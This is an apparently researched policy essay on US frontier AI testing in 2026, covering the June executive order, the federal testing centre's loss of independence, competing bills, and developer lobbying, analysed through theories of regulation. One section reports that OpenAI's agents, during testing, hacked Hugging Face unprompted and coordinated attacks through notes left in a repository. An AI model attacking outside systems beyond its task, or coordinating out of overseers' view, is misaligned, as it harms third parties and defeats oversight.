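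The White House had until then preferred to leave developers alone. It was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and had been labelled a supply chain risk by the Pentagon in response. But on 5 May the centre announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritising rapid innovation without guardrails.

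Officials were already drafting an executive order that would go further. An early draft would reportedly have made government vetting compulsory, and a later one asked for access 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but cancelled the signing, saying that he disliked "certain aspects". His decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June makes participation voluntary and asks for access 30 days before release.

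The order does not mention Mythos, but the timing strongly suggests a connection. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst.

### What the June order does

Executive Order 14409, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process for reviewing the most capable models. It works roughly as follows:

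1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides whether it crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
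4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive it next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using any of this to require a licence or permit for new models. Developers can therefore decline to take part, and the government gets no veto over releases.

The order doesn't mention the centre. It puts the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, in charge. They must consult the commerce secretary, who takes part through NIST's director. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that it is unusual for an intelligence agency to make the final designation instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The benchmarks cover only hacking, while the centre also studies biological and chemical weapons. The order provides no money of its own.

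Despite the ban on compulsory licensing, the government soon restricted access to AI models by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the government later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The government let some trusted partners back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

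The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded, however, that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. Other people had more influence. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Developers may be free to refuse a review under the June order, but they now know that the government can shut down their products by other means.

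### A framework that few have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Those not invited had to rely on press reports.

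According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for the developer's own employees. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review and encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release.

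The framework leaves out open-weight models. The government can download these once they are public, so it has less need for an agreement with the developer. But it gets no advance warning of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall one after thousands of people have copied it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, writes that some open-model companies fear customers will prefer closed models because they seem to have government approval.

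It is unclear how much of the framework is in operation. CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. American officials were evidently reviewing models by September, since they wanted to see them before Britain's institute did. But without the text or a list of reviewed models, outsiders can't tell whether those reviews followed the August rules, or whether any developer has refused a review.

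On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire independent auditors or evaluators to check their controls, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. For these checks, at least, the administration preferred private auditing to a larger public laboratory.

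### The centre loses its directors and its independence

While the White House was building its own process, the centre lost two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and lost the job after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former energy official, replaced him and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official told Axios Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting director.

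On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the June order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group tasks that the centre already performed. Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing as far as possible.

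The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, as did a joint test with Britain of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. The test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, even though the administration's plan had asked for them the year before. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, demanded an explanation in August (Khanna, 2026).

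In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre now rarely publishes its test results for particular models, but it still publishes guidance on AI testing. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during AI training and testing, including shutting down unwanted behaviour and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks.

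An order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and as the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, which leaves the classified work to others.

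Control was moving to the White House as well. In about April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's summary of a report by The Information. Trump had meanwhile created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

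Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a centre that reports to the president's advisers may find it easier to get its warnings heard but may also have more trouble publishing them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

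On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test without being told to. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when AI agents testing an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan's summary of the researchers' talk, the notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

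According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because leading American models kept refusing to help. The incident also exposed a gap in the June order. A government team that receives a nearly finished model 30 days before launch cannot prevent an accident that happens months earlier, during the developer's own testing.

Within two days, members of Congress had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by private auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). At a House hearing the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the Republican Jay Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the country urgently needed the centre. Kratsios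 agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit people who could earn far more in private companies.

### Two bills, two kinds of testing

Obernolte had already introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to give the centre a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending law. When the House Science Committee considered the bill on 25 June, Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

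The committee approved the bill unanimously. Its chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, also wanted more money for the centre. The $100 million would have given the centre more than Britain's institute has this year. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain more powers.

The American AI Security Act would go much further. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans, before releasing them or making substantial changes. The NSA would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the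 NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline (MeriTalk).

| | H.R. 9363 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would test | The centre, in the Commerce Department | The NSA |
| Could developers refuse? | Yes | No |
| Power to delay a release | None | Yes, within a time limit |
| Progress in 2026 | Science Committee approved it, 25 June | Referred to two House committees in November |

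Both bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, less than a month from now. If they lapse, their sponsors must start again in the new House. Gottheimer was already talking in mid-November about what the next Congress could pass.

The bills also reflect a disagreement about who should oversee AI. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has sponsored another bill with Republicans, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument depends on national security, which also best explains the June order.

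### Why a state wants to know first

Knowing what a new model can do before its release is valuable to a government even if it has no wish to stop the release. Suppose a model can find a way into the software that controls water pumps. If officials learn this a month before release, they can find the flaw and have engineers repair it. With no warning before release day, criminals and foreign spies can start looking for the flaw at the same time as the people who run the pumps.

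A government may also want to use the model. Intelligence agencies look for flaws in foreign computers, and an AI system that finds them quickly would be useful for both spying and defence. Knowing how good American models are, and how far Chinese models lag behind them, also helps officials decide which technology to protect and which foreign products to keep out of government networks. The state would have these interests even if developers tested their models perfectly and voters knew nothing about AI.

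This explanation also accounts for secrecy. Good hacking tests contain realistic problems that attackers could learn from. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on published questions. If the threshold were public, a company could aim just below it. If a published result shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, attackers learn what to use it for. The best tests may also draw on the kind of sensitive knowledge that British ministers cited in 2023, so the testers need security clearances.

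But outside researchers can't correct a benchmark they have never seen, and a company can't easily challenge a decision based on it. The five senators argued that unpredictable, secret decisions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June shutdown. Secrecy may therefore protect one part of national security while weakening another, the lead of American companies.

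### Does national security explain the funding?

The events of 2026 fit this explanation well. A model that was obviously useful to hackers appeared in April, and by June the president had asked for early access and put an intelligence agency in charge of designating models. The benchmarks are secret and cover only hacking. Security and critical infrastructure officials led the work, and the government wanted to see new models before even a close ally did.

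National security explains the voluntary design less well. A government that badly needed to know what a model could do would presumably insist on seeing it. The drafts suggest that some officials wanted to insist, and that Trump weakened the order after hearing from technology leaders. So national security may explain why the order exists, while the industry's influence explains why developers can refuse.

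Personal rivalries explain some of the rest. Removing a qualified director because he once worked for Anthropic had no obvious benefit for national security, and neither did leaving the centre out of Gold Eagle, the government's new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that omission. Transformer attributes the June shutdown to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. The security risks were real, but they don't explain why these particular people ended up in control.

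The assessments that the centre published before June 2026 are harder to reconcile with a wish for secret knowledge. The reports on Chinese models are the easiest to explain, because the government wanted foreign and American customers to read them. But publishing the results of the 2024 test of Anthropic's model gave buyers and researchers an independent check on an American developer, as the market failure explanation predicts. National security was at most a partial reason for the centre's work under Biden, and became the main one only later.

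The centre's budget is the strongest evidence against the explanation. It stayed at $10 million for three years, including the year in which Mythos appeared. Senate appropriators recently proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, more than 250 times as much. Presidents and Congress would hardly have left the centre's budget so low if they had regarded frontier testing as vital to the country's safety. The most likely defence of the explanation is that larger sums are going elsewhere. The June order gave the most sensitive work to the NSA, whose budget is secret, so the public can't tell whether total spending on AI testing has risen.

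## What AI developers asked of the United States government

While the centre's budget stayed at $10 million a year, the companies whose models it tests were asking Congress to spend more. Their requests are the best evidence that governments fund testing because developers need it. That explanation fails if private testers could do the same job, or if the companies' wishes had no effect on the people who controlled the money.

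### What developers gain from public testing

To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers need to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists resources that the company thinks no private firm can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing environments. Private testers can employ people with security clearances, as defence contractors do, but the government decides who gets a clearance and what they may see.

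A good result from an outside tester also helps a developer sell its model. A private auditor can provide one, though customers may trust it less if the developer paid for it. A government evaluation could directly give developers access to a market. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so developers would need one to sell to the federal government, a very large customer.

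Common standards help too, because a bank can compare two models more easily if both were given the same test. Companies can write standards together, but rivals that coordinate too closely may break competition law. In its blueprint, OpenAI therefore asks for legal certainty that developers may collaborate on safety.

Developers could share the cost of testing through a contract or a common fund. Only the state can cover it from taxes, but the saving to developers is tiny compared with the billions they spend on AI. If the centre had spent its whole budget on the five large developers it had agreements with, each would have received a service worth $2 million a year.

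Public testing may also help developers avoid having to get a licence for every release, because a company that hands over its models and fixes what the testers find can argue that it shouldn't need one. Developers have had another reason to want an orderly process since June 2026, when the government used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote that officials were testing models before they had finished the framework for doing so, and that companies needed a "consistent and repeatable approach".

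| Benefit | Could a private tester supply it? |
|---|---|
| Secret knowledge about weapons and attackers | Only if the government shares it |
| Credibility with customers | Largely, though less so if the developer pays |
| Common standards | Yes, if rivals cooperate and competition law allows it |
| Shared costs | Yes, but developers would have to pay |
| A milder alternative to licensing | Partly, but the government decides whether to accept it |
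| A predictable route to release | No, because the government can still intervene |

Developers therefore have good reasons to want the government's knowledge and cooperation, and little need for its money.

### The coalition letters of 2024

Developers first asked Congress as a group in a letter dated 29 July 2024, when the American institute was eight months old. In it, 49 organisations urged the leaders of two congressional committees to give the institute a permanent basis in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, sent the letter (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). A second letter, sent to the leaders of both chambers on 21 October, had more than 60 signatories.

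OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM signed both letters, and Google and Anthropic joined in October. Many of the other signatories mainly use AI or sell products built on it. They included the National Retail Federation, the audience-measurement company Nielsen and, in October, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

In July the signatories asked mostly for help with standards. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 organisations working on voluntary guidelines, and the signatories wanted a law to ensure that companies of all sizes kept a voice in that work. In October they asked explicitly for an institute that would do research and test models before release. Committees in the Senate and the House had each approved a bill to authorise it, and the signatories wanted Congress to combine the two bills before its session ended. They asked for "necessary resources" but did not specify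 an amount.

AI developers' main argument was that testing would help AI spread. They cited a December 2023 survey in which about half of small businesses considered data privacy and uncertainty over regulation to be barriers to using AI. They argued that a shop or small manufacturer cannot design its own tests, so it would be more willing to buy AI if a trusted body had worked out how to judge it. This is partly a market failure argument, because it assumes buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, but the companies selling the products also stood to gain.

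The signatories also argued that American leadership was at stake. Other countries were setting up institutes, and without its own the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules". They treated NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, because companies that help write voluntary standards are less likely to end up with burdensome ones.

These arguments match several of the benefits developers could expect, including credibility, common standards and light regulation. Neither letter mentions classified knowledge, the benefit private testers are least able to supply. In 2024, at least, developers were asking Congress more for a standards body that could also test models than for a laboratory with access to secrets.

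The Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign for AI safety, signed both letters alongside the companies. The Future of Life Institute, another safety campaigner, signed the first. The letters are therefore also evidence that organised groups wanted public testing, as the public demand explanation predicts.

The two sides had clashed that summer over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had sponsored it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill in September, between the two letters. Although the two sides disagreed about compulsory rules, both supported a voluntary institute. They argued for it on grounds of adoption and competitiveness, and neither letter mentions catastrophe. The campaigners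 may have accepted the wording they thought Congress would like best.

Both letters came too late to explain why Biden's officials created the institute or gave it $10 million. Anthropic, whose *Policy* page describes it as an advocate of well-funded testing teams inside NIST, had publicly proposed more money for NIST's work on measuring AI in April 2023, seven months before the institute existed. There is no public sign that this proposal prompted officials to create the institute.

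### OpenAI's requests in 2026

On a visit to Washington in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department and to add scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also opposed proposals that would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. CNA noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that slower releases could hurt its profits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, interpreted the visit as an effort to keep the government's new review process voluntary.

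OpenAI's blueprint, published the day before, does not support that reading. Once the centre had enough expertise and staff, the law would require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The centre could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would make the final decision, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their safety rules.

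The blueprint includes two protections for developers. A developer could release a model without penalty if the centre missed a legal deadline for finishing its evaluation, and Congress would override, or preempt, state laws on the same risks. With such a deadline, an underfunded centre would be little obstacle to a release. But OpenAI's request for a bigger budget for the centre was probably sincere, because more funding would help the centre finish more evaluations on time, and a company that wanted a weak process would have no reason to ask for that.

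By September OpenAI was putting more emphasis on binding rules. Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another to register AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what models could do. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, may also have made it harder to argue that developers needed less supervision.

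Lehane's reasons were similar to those in the 2024 letters. He argued that the United States could lead technically and still fail if people did not trust AI enough to use it, and that widespread adoption required safeguards.

On 15 September OpenAI backed a requirement for independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The June blueprint had already proposed such a mandate, so OpenAI had only moved from a general proposal to supporting part of a bill. Lehane still pointed to the blueprint as the model for federal law, and under the blueprint the centre cannot stop a release.

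### The bill requiring independent audits

Republican Jay Obernolte, who also wanted to put the centre into law, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the same day.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two levels of scrutiny. The lower level covers developers of frontier models that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. An auditor at this level would not have to judge whether the framework was any good, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

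The higher level deals with that weakness, but only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. These developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions were adequate against incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The assessment would include models used only by the developer's staff. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see the report first and ask for changes.

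Developers would choose and pay their yearly auditors. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. A developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, much as Gujarat's factories could under the old rules. The threat of losing a licence gives the verifiers of the largest companies some reason to be strict.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. OpenAI backed the audit requirement but not the whole bill.

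The idea did not come from a developer either. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) credits itself with developing and championing the system of licensed verifiers, and wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. A press release is weak evidence of its publisher's influence, but Fathom's role suggests that OpenAI was endorsing someone else's plan.

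Under the FRONTIER Act, taxpayers would fund a fairly small part of testing. Officials would write rules, license verifiers and read reports, while developers would pay private firms to examine their systems. A company that needed free public testing would be unlikely to support this arrangement. OpenAI's support fits better with a narrower version of the explanation that governments fund testing because developers need it. In this version, companies can buy most of their testing but need the government for secret knowledge and for standards that customers will recognise.

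### What the other developers wanted

Anthropic asked for stricter rules than OpenAI did. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring the largest developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, then publish its own view of them.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic thought the law should ultimately provide a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It suggested several designs in which an agency could fine a developer or forbid further releases until the developer fixed a violation, though the agency might have to go to court first and might be limited to a list of specific violations. Suggesting several options commits a company to less than supporting one bill, and Anthropic accepted that lawmakers could begin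 with something lighter.

Anthropic also took more seriously the risk that auditors would be too friendly to the developers they evaluate. It suggested paying evaluators with public money or from a common industry fund, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers when the stakes were high. It wanted the government to build its own testing capacity, which could supplement private evaluators and might eventually replace them.

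The two companies also disagreed about state laws. OpenAI wanted a comprehensive federal law to override state rules on frontier safety. Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reported.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different institution in July, based on FINRA, an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them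 before its developer could release it in the United States.

| Proposal | Who would test | Who would pay | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | The US centre, plus private auditors | Taxpayers for the centre, developers for yearly audits | None |
| Anthropic, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps later the government | Undecided, with public money and an industry fund among the options | Yes, in one of several forms |
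| Google DeepMind, July | An industry standards body | Industry | None at first, then a compulsory pass |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the Hassabis plan "important", and Altman praised it too (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Altman's praise seems inconsistent with his campaign against government approvals a month earlier, because requiring systems to pass a test would be much like requiring approval. He may have changed his mind or preferred an approval process that the industry paid for and helped to run. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to agree on outside testing before release, and on a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous.

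Meta's position in 2026 is less clear. It signed both 2024 letters, but when the centre announced new testing agreements in May, Meta was not among the five large American developers that had one.

None of these companies made its support conditional on taxpayers paying for the tests. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body, Anthropic was open to one, and OpenAI accepted private audits alongside a larger public centre. This suggests that they were not mainly seeking a subsidy.

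### Stigler's theory of regulation

Companies' requests for rules fit a theory that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his argument that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his theory, industries buy regulation from politicians with votes and campaign money. In return, a government can offer an industry money, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products or fixed prices.

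Voters usually lose from such a bargain, but each loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it. A handful of companies with a lot at stake can organise much more easily. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where more farms had trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to the railways.

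Some of what developers asked for fits this theory. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using rules to hold back smaller firms. The Decoder reported that he was reacting largely to Anthropic's support for a California transparency law. Compliance costs a small company more in proportion to its income, but the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework both exempt small developers, so most of the burden would fall on the companies asking for the rules. The accusation is more plausible in the case of a fast-growing rival, which would outgrow the exemption after the established companies had hired their auditors and written their paperwork.

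Preemption may be worth more to AI companies than free testing or protection from start-ups. One national law is cheaper to obey than many state laws, and companies would have to oppose stricter proposals in only one legislature. Congressman Obernolte's office says one purpose of the FRONTIER Act is to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Stigler's theory can easily explain why OpenAI wanted preemption, but it less easily explains why Anthropic asked for a power to block its own products and defended the states' right to legislate.

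There is some evidence that industry influences which rules pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practices had become law. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation, but legislators might also prefer such rules because they know companies can follow them.

### Elster and Cohen on explaining by benefits

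Even a perfect match between a policy and an industry's interests would not fully explain why the policy exists. The social theorist Jon Elster made this objection to Marxists, who often noticed that a policy helped capitalists and then treated the benefit as the reason for the policy. A benefit comes after the policy and cannot cause it by itself, so an explanation also has to identify what connects the two.

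In biology, natural selection spreads useful traits without anyone planning it. A thicker coat, for example, spreads because it helps an animal survive the winter and have offspring. Elster argued that social scientists who explain an institution by its unplanned benefits must find a similar loop, in which the benefit to a group leads that group to act in ways that keep the institution going. He thought they seldom found one.

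The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good grounds for such an explanation before we know how it works. Naturalists before Darwin saw that animals' features suited their habitats. They were right to think that the usefulness of those features helped explain them, although they did not know the mechanism. Cohen agreed that some mechanism must exist, but he thought that if an institution regularly appears where it would be useful and not elsewhere, we may reasonably believe that its usefulness is part of the cause. Elster answered that some third factor might produce both the usefulness and the institution.

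Public testing of AI does not meet Cohen's standard, which would require many independent cases of testing bodies appearing where developers stood to gain and not appearing elsewhere. The first institutes copied one another, and Britain spends several times as much as the United States although most of the leading Western developers are American. The growing capability of models is also an obvious third factor, because it makes outside testing more useful to developers and makes officials more worried for reasons of their own.

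There are too few cases to establish a pattern, so the developer-needs explanation has to meet Elster's demand for a mechanism. Lobbying is the obvious candidate. It would explain how the benefit to developers led to the policy if companies wanted public testing, asked for it and got it because they asked.

### Did the lobbying work?

The 2024 letters are a fairly good test of the developers' influence on Congress, because they made a specific public request with a deadline. More than 60 organisations, including nearly all the leading developers, asked Congress to pass a law by the end of its session. Congress did not pass one, and the institute's budget did not rise that year or in the next two. In June 2026 the centre still existed only by decision of the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

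One failure does not prove that developers lack influence. Congress passes few bills, and signing a letter takes a company almost no effort. Developers might have succeeded if they had cared about the institute as much as they care about, say, taxes or export rules. But if public testing was a low priority for them, that would still weaken the developer-needs explanation.

OpenAI's requests in June 2026 had mixed results at best. The company wanted civilian scientists at the centre to lead the evaluation of frontier models. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president's order, issued the same week, gave that role to the National Security Agency. Three weeks after Altman's visit, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to authorise more money for the centre. But Altman did not need to persuade Obernolte, who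 had already led one of the two bills that the 2024 letters supported.

AI developers had more success in keeping testing voluntary than in getting the government to pay for the testing they said they wanted. In May 2026 Trump postponed a broader executive order after some technology leaders called him, and the version he signed made testing voluntary. Opponents of a rule may need to persuade only the president, while a larger budget has to pass both chambers of Congress. This difference would help explain why the American centre has lacked both money and the power to compel developers to take part.

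Industry support may have mattered most in early 2025, when it and pressure from Congress helped the institute survive the administration's job cuts. Developers backed the institute because they found it useful, and their backing helped keep it open, which is close to the loop that Elster asked for. The companies acted deliberately, so this is an ordinary case of people defending something they value. Their support explains the institute's survival better than its creation.

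By July 2026, the industry's push for a favorable federal law was struggling, and OpenAI was spending more of its time lobbying the states, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that requires outside audits of AI developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the campaign group that had signed both 2024 letters under its earlier name, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

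## Public opinion, campaigns and the 2026 United States elections

The public usually agrees with campaigners for AI safety. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Large majorities in Britain and the United States also say in polls that powerful models should be tested before release. Yet developers in both countries can still refuse government tests, and the American centre gets only $10 million a year.

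### Why a worried majority may get nothing

The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of failure in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who contributed nothing to it. Each person therefore does better by leaving the work to others. A large group whose members each have a little at stake may never organise, even if they all agree. A small group with a lot at stake can organise more easily, because each member gets a noticeable share of the gain.

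Suppose public testing would be worth $2 to each of 250 million American adults, and a $5 million campaign would be enough to win it. The campaign would cost two cents per adult, far less than the benefit. But someone who gives $20 pays for only 1/250,000 of the campaign and raises its chance of success by roughly that much, so her expected gain is less than a thousandth of a cent. A developer that would lose $100 million from compulsory testing can justify spending the same $5 million on lobbying if it cuts the chance of a testing law passing by more than five percentage points.

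Olson thought large groups could organise if members got something that other people didn't, such as a union's legal help, or if membership was compulsory. AI safety campaigns can offer few such benefits.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson accepted much of this argument but pointed out that Congress had passed many laws that organised industries opposed. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many.

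| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to campaign for people who have not organised |
| Many pay | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists | Majoritarian politics: leaders act if they think most people approve |

Public testing's place in this table depends on its design. A law that made developers pay for compulsory tests, and let a bad result block a release, would put the cost on a few companies and spread the benefit across the population. Wilson would expect such a law to need a determined campaigner. Voluntary testing that is free for developers costs each taxpayer almost nothing and gives developers little reason to oppose it, so officials can set it up without a mass movement. Public pressure would matter most for compulsory testing,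 which neither Britain nor the United States has.

Wilson called the campaigners he described entrepreneurs. They stir up a feeling that people already have, often with the help of a scandal, and put the industry on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. Sympathetic journalists and politicians then act on behalf of millions of people who will never join a campaign.

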